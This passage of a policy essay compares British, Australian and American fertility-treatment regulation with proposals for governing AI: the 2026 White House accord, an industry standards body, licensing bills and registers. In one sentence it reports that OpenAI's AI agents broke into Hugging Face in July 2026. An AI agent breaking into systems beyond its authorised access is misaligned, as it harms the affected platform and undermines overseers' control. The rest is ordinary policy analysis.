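British doctors and scientists expected to benefit from a law. After Powell's bill, they especially wanted clear legal permission for embryo research. American doctors have had more reason to fear legislators than to seek their help, and the ASRM's long discussion of Italy reads as a warning against legislating. A profession that runs its own scheme usually has some influence over whether the government replaces that scheme, so what its members expect from a law matters a lot.

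The VLA also had a planned successor, the statutory authority that the Warnock report had recommended. A recommendation isn't enough unless a government is willing to spend time on it. Ireland's commission had asked for a regulator long before the country passed a law. In Australia, two widely reported errors gave government a reason to act within months.

The VLA may have slowed the British law by making the problem look less urgent. The six-year wait is consistent with this, but the fight over embryo research explains it at least as well.

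### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Duball gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump, who prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

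The accord's signatories promised to introduce internal controls on their models, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

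One of the signatories, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to him and reported that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but that neither company signed and the accord set no penalties. A research funder and a professional college founded the VLA, which gave it some distance from the centres it inspected, more than the accord has from the companies it covers.

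It also had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

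The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be internal to each company. VLA inspectors, by contrast, applied one set of guidelines to every centre. If six auditors each check a different company against its own rules, all six could report full compliance without anyone learning which company is safest.

Opinions on the accord are divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

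It is unclear whether the accord will lead to a law. Its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", which points less clearly to legislation than the VLA's openly temporary status did. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising cooperation with AI companies over regulating them. Even a government that wants a law may not get one passed. The Biden administration announced an earlier set of company commitments in July 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills, but Congress still has not passed a general law on advanced AI.

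Some pressures could still lead to a federal law. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the breach may yet do for American AI what the Monash errors did for Australian IVF. The companies could also come to want a statute for the same reason British embryologists did. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and said it was unclear which laws might apply. A law that defined reasonable care would reduce that uncertainty. For now, though, the accord looks more likely to take the place of a federal law than to lead to one.

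### An industry-run regulator for AI

A more ambitious plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for the most advanced AI. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal of the same type.

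Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work. Britain followed the same sequence in the 1980s, but here the move from voluntary to mandatory is planned from the start. That move is the plan's weak point, because somebody must decide that the process works, and companies that dislike the tests will have reasons to say it doesn't.

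American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, whereas VLA licensing was voluntary. Expulsion from FINRA can therefore end a firm's business. FINRA is closer to the old Australian system, in which the industry awarded a licence that the law required.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three former officials and policy researchers, supports the general idea but finds serious problems with the design. If AI companies pay for their own evaluation, the body could end up like the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated. FINRA addresses this risk with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, although the public members' independence can weaken over time. The article goes further and recommends that AI companies not fund any of the work of defining "safe", though they could fund shared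 testing equipment.

Evaluators also need access to the models. At present, each company decides for each release whether to grant it under a confidentiality agreement, much as an IVF clinic could decide whether to admit the VLA. The body would also be a prime target for spies because it would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models, a risk that fertility inspectors never faced.

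For AI already in use, the timing of the tests is a bigger difficulty. A review before release does not cover models already built into other products, and a certificate becomes unreliable if the system later changes, according to the article. An effective scheme would have to retest models after release and would need the right to do so.

| Scheme | Who joins | Who checks | What happens on refusal |
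|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Licensing Authority, UK | IVF clinics and embryo researchers that apply | Members of the authority, usually by visiting | No approval, but the centre may carry on |
| US professional accreditation and guidelines | Clinics that choose to | Private accreditors, every few years | No legal penalty |
| Australian accreditation before the reforms | In effect, every IVF clinic | Certification firms, using an industry committee's code | The clinic cannot lawfully do IVF |
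| White House accord | Six AI companies | An auditor that each company hires | No penalty |
| Hassabis's proposed standards body | Developers of the most advanced models | The body's own testers, before release | No penalty at first; later, no release in the US |

### Companion apps and hiring software

Both AI schemes concern developers of the most advanced models. They come closest to covering general-purpose models, where a few companies matter most, although the absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the accord is a significant gap. Neither scheme covers a firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model, or an employer that uses software to reject applicants. The VLA similarly left out donor insemination. Self-regulation has tended to start with the newest and most frightening practices, so people affected by older or duller ones wait longer for protection.

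Voluntary licences could exist for these products too, but they work only if someone with power cares whether a supplier has one. For hiring software, that could be the employer. A large company worried about discrimination claims might refuse to buy an uncertified system, and a few such customers could lead most suppliers to get certified. The certificate would still have to test what matters to applicants, who don't pay for it.

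Companion apps have no comparable buyer. A lonely fifteen-year-old is unlikely to check for a certificate before downloading one. Apple and Google could require certification before allowing such apps in their stores, which would give the scheme force without a new law. But the two companies would then decide what counts as a safe companion, and Google develops AI models itself.

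## Statutory licensing

Statutory licensing makes an activity illegal unless a public authority has approved the person and place that carry it out. A British IVF clinic, for example, has to satisfy the regulator before it treats its first patient. Until 1991 a clinic could fail the profession's own inspection and carry on treating patients, but today whoever ran it could go to prison for doing so. Most products are regulated after they go on sale. A company can sell a new toaster without prior approval, and the authorities step in later if it proves unsafe.

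### What British law bans

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bans some things outright. For example, nobody may keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days or place one in an animal, and the HFEA cannot license either. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

Other activities are illegal only without a licence. They include creating embryos outside the body, storing eggs or sperm, and treating patients with donated eggs or sperm. The maximum sentence for doing any of these without a licence is two years. Some treatment needs no licence. For example, a doctor can inseminate a woman with her partner's sperm if nobody has processed or stored it first.

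Anyone designing a licence for AI would also have to decide what no licence can permit and what is harmless enough not to need one.

### The person responsible, the conditions and the code

Each British licence names an individual, the "person responsible", who supervises the work. At a treatment clinic, this person must have a suitable qualification, usually in medicine, biology or nursing, and at least two years of relevant experience. The person responsible must ensure the staff are suitable and the equipment is adequate, and must report to the HFEA on the cause of any serious incident. Mixing up two patients' embryos counts as a serious incident even if it injures nobody.

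The HFEA's 2022 discussion paper, *Regulatory reform*, describes a weakness in this arrangement. The person responsible has heavy duties but no formal power to change anything. That rarely mattered when private clinics belonged to the doctors who ran them. Now that many belong to groups with outside investors, the person responsible may have to persuade head office to pay for another embryologist. The HFEA does not vet a private clinic's owners or check that it is financially viable, although schools and care providers face such checks.

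A law requiring every AI company to name a safety chief would face the same difficulty, because naming someone on the licence would achieve little unless that person could delay a launch.

Every licence also carries conditions. The clinic must let inspectors in at any reasonable time, keep records and work only at approved premises. It must not pay for eggs or sperm except as the HFEA allows. Before treating a woman, it must consider the welfare of any child who may be born.

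Parliament left many details to a code of practice, which the HFEA writes and a minister approves. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but the HFEA can take it into account when deciding whether to change or revoke a licence. This lets the regulator update its expectations without a new law, which would be at least as useful for AI as it is for fertility treatment.

### Inspections and new techniques

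The HFEA's *How we regulate* explains that inspectors visit a clinic before it gets or renews a licence, sometimes without warning, and ask its patients for their views. A licence committee reads the inspectors' report and decides whether to license the clinic. New clinics get a licence for two years and established ones for up to four, and the HFEA publishes the inspection reports. Under the Act, licensed premises should normally be inspected at least every two years. The HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021 2022* reports that clinics have a full inspection every four years and a shorter one in between. The HFEA extended some licences to five years, the legal maximum, because of the Covid pandemic.

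The two-year rule ensures that inspectors visit every clinic regularly, but they have to visit the best clinics as often as the worst. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) proposes letting the regulator vary the timing of inspections so that inspectors can spend more time on clinics that worry them.

A new technique needs more than one approval if it involves something the Act forbids. A clinic may transfer only a "permitted" embryo, meaning one whose DNA nobody has altered. However, the Act allows ministers to make an exception for techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, an inherited disorder of the structures that supply cells with energy. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the exception, and a clinic still needs a licence to use the technique.

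Parliament decides whether a practice should be allowed at all, and the HFEA decides who is competent to carry it out. This division of labour is sensible but slow. It also leaves a gap, because many new products raise no question of principle but don't work very well. The HFEA has no enforcement powers over the unproven "add-ons" that clinics sell alongside IVF.

### What the regulator can do to a failing clinic

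When inspectors find a problem, the HFEA usually starts with recommendations and meetings with the person responsible. Its formal powers are to change, suspend or revoke the licence, and it cannot fine anyone.

These powers sound like a ladder, but the HFEA says it can reach the lower rungs only by way of the top one. Before it adds a condition or suspends a licence, it must have grounds to revoke that licence, or at least suspect that it has. A clinic with persistent but moderate failings may therefore stay below standard for longer than it should. (The wording of the Act seems slightly more generous. One subsection lets the HFEA add or change a condition without mentioning grounds for revocation, but the regulator evidently doesn't feel able to rely on it.)

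Suspending a clinic's licence also hurts its patients, who aren't at fault. A patient who has been taking drugs to ripen her eggs needs them collected within days, so she can't wait while her clinic disputes the suspension. In its briefing for a Lords debate in June 2026, the HFEA argued that a fine would often be more proportionate because it would give the clinic a reason to improve with little effect on existing patients.

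Some respondents to the HFEA's consultation thought that rich clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business, or pass them on to patients. The HFEA replied that, based on experience in other sectors, fines were highly likely to improve compliance. Their effect depends largely on their size. If a clinic saves £200,000 by breaking a rule and has a one in four chance of getting caught, a fine below £800,000 leaves it better off on average.

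Clinics can also slow the process down. A clinic facing the loss of its licence has 28 days to ask for a hearing, and can then appeal to an independent committee and, on a point of law, to the High Court. Unless the HFEA has suspended the licence, a contested decision does not take effect until the committee has finished, which can take many months. A single clinic can use the same procedure to contest a change to the standard licence conditions for all clinics. The HFEA admits that the risk of a challenge can deter it from making such changes, even ones that nearly all clinics support.

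A 2023 government review of the HFEA also assessed the proposals for reform. In June 2026 the HFEA was still reporting that the way it regulates had not changed since 1990.

### Whether licensing makes treatment safer

British clinics reported incidents in less than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25, according to the HFEA. That is a good record, although the total could still be several hundred incidents.

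The figure doesn't show that licensing made treatment safe. Britain has no unlicensed IVF clinics for comparison, and clinics have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and their reputations. Clinics also report their own incidents, so a clinic that reports every small error will look worse than one that doesn't, and a mix-up that nobody notices won't appear in the statistics. To measure the effect of licensing, researchers would need incident rates from before 1991, or from a similar country without licences, counted in the same way.

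There is a national figure because the licence requires every clinic to report. AI regulators have nothing similar for companion chatbots or hiring software. A count of known failures, alongside the number of users, might be the most useful result of an AI licence in its first few years.

The HFEA calls multiple births the biggest health risk from IVF. It says it has greatly reduced them by working with professional and patient groups, but has no direct power over the few clinics where rates remain high. One of its main successes therefore came through persuasion. Persuasion probably works better when it comes from the body that issues the licences, but this too is hard to prove.

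### Licensing a developer, a model or a use

A British fertility licence covers an activity at a particular place under a named person. The HFEA does not separately approve the doctor's microscope. People who want to license AI often don't specify what the licence would cover, and at least three different things could need approval.

A government could license the developer. It would check whether the company keeps its models secure, employs competent people and has a way of dealing with accidents. The licence would stay valid when the company released a new version, which makes it practical for software that changes every few months. Licensing the developer is the closest of the three options to licensing a clinic. However, a well-run company can still release a bad product.

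Alternatively, a government could license each model, much as a medicines regulator approves each drug. Inspectors would test the model that people will use. A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer may change a model a week later, so the law would have to define how large a change requires a new approval. Too low a threshold would force companies to seek approval for even minor bug fixes, while too high a threshold could let the model on sale differ greatly from the one approved.

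The remaining option is to license a use, such as choosing which job applicants to interview. The same model could draft emails without a licence but would need one to reject applicants. The regulator would need to understand only how well the model does the licensed job, not everything it can do. This approach suits automated hiring, and probably companion chatbots, better than the other two options. It works less well for general-purpose models, where it has the same shared-supplier problem as regulation by sector.

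### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried licensing a use of AI. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a state-approved pilot lets Nolla Health's AI system prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

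Doctors' supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor has to approve every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the prescriptions afterwards. After that, they check a sample each week.

The approval covers one task by one company's system, and the short list of treatments limits the harm a mistake can do. It doesn't allow the system to prescribe heart drugs, for example, even if the underlying model could. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the state will know, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That seems reasonable for acne cream, but a drug that could kill one patient in 500 would need a far longer trial.

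The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the physicians check each prescription carefully. If a company replaces its model after patient 500, the new system has no record, so the count should restart at zero. Physicians who have approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may also read the next ten less carefully. A regulator could test for this by including a few prescriptions that are deliberately wrong.

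Utah's pilot had an advantage over most late regulation because the law already reserved prescribing for qualified professionals. The pilot made an exception to a familiar ban, and nobody yet depended on an AI dermatologist. Companion chatbots and hiring software are already in use without any such ban. Licensing them would first mean banning what people do now, and a staged start like Utah's would mean supervising products that already have many users.

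### What a licence would need in the three test cases

The argument for licensing AI depends on four assumptions: someone identifiable can hold the licence, inspectors can check whether a standard is met, the regulator would really use its penalty, and there are enough staff to do the work. For British fertility clinics, the assumption about penalties holds only in part, and the other three hold.

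Identifying the licensee is easiest for general-purpose models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed American framework, counts roughly five frontier developers, meaning those with the most advanced models. For hiring software, the licensee could be the supplier or the employer. There are fewer suppliers, but the employer is easier to reach because it has staff and offices in the country where it is recruiting. A regulator can find the operator of a companion app because the operator usually has an account with an app store. If someone downloads a free model and runs a companion on their own computer, the only possible licensee is the user.

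The standard for hiring software is probably the easiest to check. An inspector could submit the same 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the names from male to female, and see whether the software picks different people. This test would give a numerical result, but it wouldn't catch every kind of unfairness, and the inspector would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Inspectors could also check whether a companion chatbot gives a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, but it would be much harder to test whether the chatbot makes people lonelier over a year, which may matter more. With a general-purpose model, inspectors can look for specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they can't certify that the model is safe for every product that other companies will build on it.

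The HFEA's experience is most relevant to penalties. If a regulator suspended the licence of a widely used model, every business that relies on it would lose service the same day, including any bank that uses it for customer service. A company might reasonably doubt that any government would do this. Closing a companion chatbot raises a smaller version of the problem, because it punishes the users who are most attached to it. A threat to suspend hiring software is more believable, because the employer could go back to reading applications itself, although this would be expensive.

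A regulator could avoid the all-or-nothing choice by restricting part of a service. The HFEA gives the example of stopping a clinic's donor treatments while its other treatments continue. An AI regulator could stop a companion app from accepting new users or anyone under 18, while existing adult users keep their access. It could bar a general-purpose model from new products while businesses that already depend on it find a replacement. Legislators should write powers like these into the law from the start, together with fines.

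Lawsuits can also supply some of the pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that holding companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give their other duties consequences. Having a licence shouldn't excuse a company in court, and it doesn't excuse clinics under British fertility law. The 1990 Act even extended the right to sue to children born disabled because of a wrongful act in selecting or handling an embryo.

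The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement for approval before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with releases. It thinks that, with about five companies to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The regulator may still need a large staff to cover five companies, because each can release several models a year and experts in testing them are in short supply. For AI used in hiring, a regulator could save effort by approving the supplier's product once and then checking a sample of employers. Companion apps are cheap to make, so inspectors could never test them all and would have to concentrate on the most popular.

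None of the three cases passes on every point. General-purpose models have few developers but are hard to switch off. Hiring software seems the best candidate for a licence.

### The American bills

American politicians have concentrated on general-purpose models. By 4 December 2026 there were three serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave tougher state laws in force.

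| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would test the models | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
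| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan's new version, with no formal Republican co-leader | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The SAFE AI Act appears closer to that idea than his own bill, because it would put evaluators inside the companies, though they would work for the government.

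Strictly speaking, only the MONITOR Act would create a licence, because it bans release without prior approval. A power to block releases lets a company release a model unless the government objects. If the regulator falls behind, a company must wait under a licensing law, but under a power to object it may release the model while officials are still reading the test results. The SAFE AI Act falls somewhere between the two, since evaluators would test models before the company used them, even internally.

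The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in other respects. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

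The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the Commerce Secretary would be in an even more awkward position than the HFEA, able to shut down a model but without most of the milder tools. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks already use would be a drastic first step.

Politicians' views have moved quickly. In July, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors, to set uniform national standards and prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, a draft from Senate negotiators included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI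 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, the main proposals no longer combined federal rules with overriding state laws.

The United States may already have a licensing system without having passed a law to create one. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) described a voluntary government review before release and asked whether it was truly voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to formalize this approach.

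British clinics know their regulator's rules, can read its reports on their competitors and have a right of appeal. An AI developer that needs an official's goodwill under an unpublished framework has much less protection. The public also can't check whether the official's review is strict or just friendly. A licensing statute could therefore limit the government's power over AI companies as well as add to it, a benefit that opponents of licensing tend to overlook.

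Like the voluntary schemes, the three bills would probably do little about companion apps or hiring software.

### Cost, delay, capture and the advantage to large companies

Licensed businesses complain about cost, and they are sometimes right. About 16 years after the British Act, the Progress Educational Trust published an account of what clinics wanted from a review of the law. The clinics wanted less expense and paperwork, and were wary of "regulation creep" and of rules that were no longer useful. Clinics have an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but the HFEA itself now wants to reduce the burden on those that comply.

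AI companies also worry that inspectors will see their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal for CAISI to license auditors rather than developers. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk. The proposal also set a penalty of $1 million per violation, which could put a small firm out of business but might barely affect a company that spends billions on data centres.

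Delay also does harm. If a model would help doctors catch more cancers, some patients will die because of each month of review, though nobody can identify them. That month of review might also reveal a fault that would have hurt other people. Proponents of licensing should admit that they are trading one harm against the other, and that the right length of review depends on how bad the worst mistake could be.

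The law can also become outdated. Parliament has substantially revised the 1990 Act only once, in 2008, and left the HFEA's licensing framework largely intact. The HFEA is now trying to regulate online fertility services with powers designed for doctors in physical clinics. An AI law whose main powers went 36 years without an update would be useless long before then. Putting the details in a code of practice helps, but a code can't give the regulator a penalty that the statute left out.

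Capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. It can begin before the regulator exists, while companies are helping to write the law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models before political opinion turned against licensing. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

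A law isn't necessarily bad because a company supports it. British embryologists lobbied for a statute that still dictates when they must destroy embryos. But the details of a company's draft deserve suspicion, especially any clause that would protect it from lawsuits or from stricter rules later on. The regulator also needs staff who are willing to offend a future employer, and they are hard to find when AI companies pay so much more than governments.

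Licences favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. A $5 million application would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, and a start-up with $10 million half of its revenue. The original FRONTIER Act dealt with this by varying the requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance.

That works reasonably well for general-purpose models, since the most advanced ones cost a lot to develop. It works badly for companion chatbots, because a company with six employees can have a million teenage users. A licence for companions should depend on who uses them and how many users they have, regardless of the company's size. Small developers could start with a cheap provisional licence for a few thousand adult users, and face the full inspection only if they wanted more users or younger ones.

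## Registers and traceability

Licensing controls who may provide a treatment, but someone who wants to know twenty years later which donor the clinic used needs a register. This is an official record that links donors, treatments and births.

A clinic's own files cover only the treatment it provided, and they may be lost when the clinic moves or closes. Published statistics cover every clinic but leave out the names, so nobody can use them to find a donor.

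British law requires the HFEA to keep a register of donors, treatments and children, another of licences, and a third of serious adverse events. Governments have begun to build similar lists of AI systems and AI incidents. These lists rarely record which people a system affected, whereas the main purpose of a donor register is to connect people.

### How the donor registers work

The British register covers treatment in licensed clinics from 1 August 1991 onwards. The HFEA believes the register is the world's longest-running database of fertility treatment, according to the papers for its *Authority meeting* (2026).

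One birth can involve two clinics. The clinic that recruits a donor sends the donor's details to the HFEA, and the clinic that treats the patient reports the treatment and its outcome. The treating clinic should also inform the recruiting clinic, because the HFEA's *Clinic FAQs* (2023) makes the recruiting clinic responsible for keeping each donor within the limit of ten families. If the treating clinic forgets to report a birth, the recruiting clinic may let the donor exceed the limit, and the child's half-siblings may never learn that the child exists.

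The guidance to clinics and the HFEA's *Apply for information* page set out who can ask for what:

| Applicant | Minimum age | What the HFEA can release |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of a donor-conceived child | None | A description of the donor without the name; the number, sex and birth years of the donor's other children from donation |
| Donor-conceived person | 16 | The same |
| Donor-conceived person | 18 | The donor's name, date of birth and last known address, if the donor is identifiable; contact details of half-siblings who agree |
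| Donor | None | The number, sex and birth years of the children |
| Two donor-conceived people in a relationship | 16 | Whether they are genetically related |

When a request arrives, staff list all the donor's treatments and look into any with an unclear outcome. They then ask the recruiting clinic to compare the list with its own files, which it should do within 28 days. A second staff member checks the answer before it goes out. This process catches errors such as wrong donor codes and frozen embryo transfers that a clinic forgot to report as involving a donor.

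The HFEA's register can be wrong or incomplete. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists, among its main risks, that DNA tests could show some older data to be wrong. A few clinics had also not yet submitted billable treatment cycles for September 2021 to March 2026, so the HFEA sent them estimated bills.

Victoria's Central Register works similarly. Its staff also check clinics' reports of births with the state's births registry, according to a Victorian Government job advertisement. This is a valuable safeguard because the registry gets its information independently of the clinics. The state also has a Voluntary Register, through which donors, parents and donor-conceived people can exchange letters, photographs and contact details if both sides agree.

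### Records lost before the law required them

The UK has no central record of donors from before August 1991, and Victoria has none from before July 1988. In *The History of Donor Conception Records in Victoria*, Kelly and Dempsey (2018) traced what happened to Victoria's earlier files. They drew on 32 interviews, mostly with former staff, donors and parents from three hospital programmes that began in the 1970s. They could find nothing new about the doctors who had inseminated women in private rooms since the 1940s.

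All three hospitals promised donors anonymity but kept records that could identify them. At Prince Henry's Hospital, the first donor whose surname began with A was coded A1. Staff wrote "A1" in a patient's file next to the date of each insemination. A card for A1 listed the women who had received his sperm, by number, with a P for each pregnancy and a B for each birth. His name was in a separate folder that only the head of the laboratory could open. The hospitals used these codes for their own purposes, such as counting each donor's children or giving a couple a second child by the same man.

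Whether the records survived depended largely on who looked after them. When the Royal Women's Hospital moved in 2008, a long-serving staff member who had helped set up the system supervised the transfer. Prince Henry's records went to the state archive, where they are in good condition, though some are in pencil. The Queen Victoria programme occupied five sites between 1974 and 1988, and its clinicians kept the records themselves, outside any hospital's rules. Most of those records disappeared during a move in 1987, though the clinicians insist that nobody destroyed them on purpose.

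By then, Victoria had passed its law on assisted reproduction, but the duty to keep records had not yet taken effect. In the meantime, the directors at Prince Henry's had their files put in order. A duty to preserve existing records from the day the law passed might have saved the Queen Victoria files at very little cost.

Some records from Queen Victoria survived. Staff at Monash IVF, the programme's successor, confirmed to Kelly and Dempsey that they still had a "pregnancy book" that nurses had kept from 1978. Old records are evidently worth searching for even after the people in charge have said they are gone.

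Even careful records could fail when sperm crossed a state border. When a donor reached his limit in Victoria, Prince Henry's and Queen Victoria sometimes sent his remaining sperm to South Australia without telling him. None of Kelly and Dempsey's interviewees could say whether donors kept the same code there. Australia's six donor registries still cannot share information, according to *Australian Donor Registries*, a summary of a conference talk by the law firm Page Provan.

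Since 2017 every donor-conceived adult in Victoria has had a legal right to know the donor's identity. That right has made the surviving files much more valuable, but it can't help people whose files are missing.

### Waiting times in Britain

The first people with a right to learn their donor's name under Britain's 2005 rules turned 18 in late 2023. The HFEA projected that about 766 people would be eligible in 2023–24, rising to 11,427 by 2030, according to the website PHB.

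So far the HFEA has coped well. In 2025–26 it received 1,119 requests for information and dealt with 1,698, which cut the queue from 768 in April 2025 to 226 in March 2026. Most of the requests it dealt with came from parents (749) or donors (416), and only 533 came from donor-conceived people. The average wait fell from 61 days in the first three months of 2026 to 23 days in May. By then the queue was so short that the HFEA was missing its target of cutting it by 40 requests a month, which it now plans to replace.

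These averages cover only requests that the HFEA has finished. If a clinic takes six months to reply, the applicant's wait doesn't enter the figures until the case closes. The HFEA said that missing replies from clinics and data problems were holding up some requests in May.

If the projections are right, about fifteen times as many people will be eligible to apply by 2030 as in 2023–24. The HFEA's chief executive has told its board that the regulator would need more money if a larger share of them applied.

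### Victoria after its specialist authority closed

A specialist body, the Victorian Assisted Reproductive Treatment Authority (VARTA), managed Victoria's registers until it closed on 31 December 2024. The state's Department of Health took over the next day. *Donor conception explained*, from the news outlet The Daily Aus, describes the closure as part of a drive to cut costs.

The same article reports that in 2024 VARTA put a sperm donor called Toby in touch with a mother of twins about a day after she applied. Another mother applied to the department and heard nothing. Her six-year-old son spent almost two years believing that Toby didn't want to meet him, until the two mothers found each other and his mother reached Toby that way.

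Payne (2025), in *Families left behind after VARTA dissolution*, raised a similar case in the state parliament in October 2025. A family had applied to the Voluntary Register when their son was 16. He was now 18, and they had heard nothing in almost two years. Payne, who is donor-conceived and had opposed closing VARTA, blamed the transition. But the wait must have begun well before VARTA closed, so the old authority was probably responsible for part of it.

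In July 2026, the Victorian Department of Health acknowledged in *Management of the donor conception registers* that many people had been waiting a long time. About 20% of applicants to the Voluntary Register had completed its new process and exchanged information. On the Central Register, staff had started to release descriptions of donors and expected to begin releasing identities in late 2026, nearly two years after the department took over the registers. The department told The Daily Aus that applicants to the Voluntary Register now generally get an outcome within a few weeks.

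The department says the delay arose because it had to review the records it inherited and rebuild the procedures, so that it released only information that was accurate, lawful and safe to disclose. This is a reasonable aim, since giving someone the wrong name could do serious harm. But for new matches, it has also decided not to use the letters or consents that people gave VARTA, so a donor who agreed to contact years ago must agree again.

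The Victorian Department of Health's *Assisted Reproductive Treatment reforms* (2024) lists the removal of compulsory counselling and some new paperwork, but the rules on who could see which records otherwise stayed the same. The handover of the register therefore seems the most likely cause of the trouble. A government that moves a register to save money should budget for keeping the staff who know how to use it.

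### Registers of AI systems

The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Suppliers must enter their name, the product's name and purpose, a short description of the data the product uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private employers do not have to. A job applicant could therefore look up a product in the database but not find out there whether the shop that rejected her had used it.

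These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.

National registers of government software have been running for longer, and their early record is poor. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing software that influences decisions about the public, and central government departments have had to use it since 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January.

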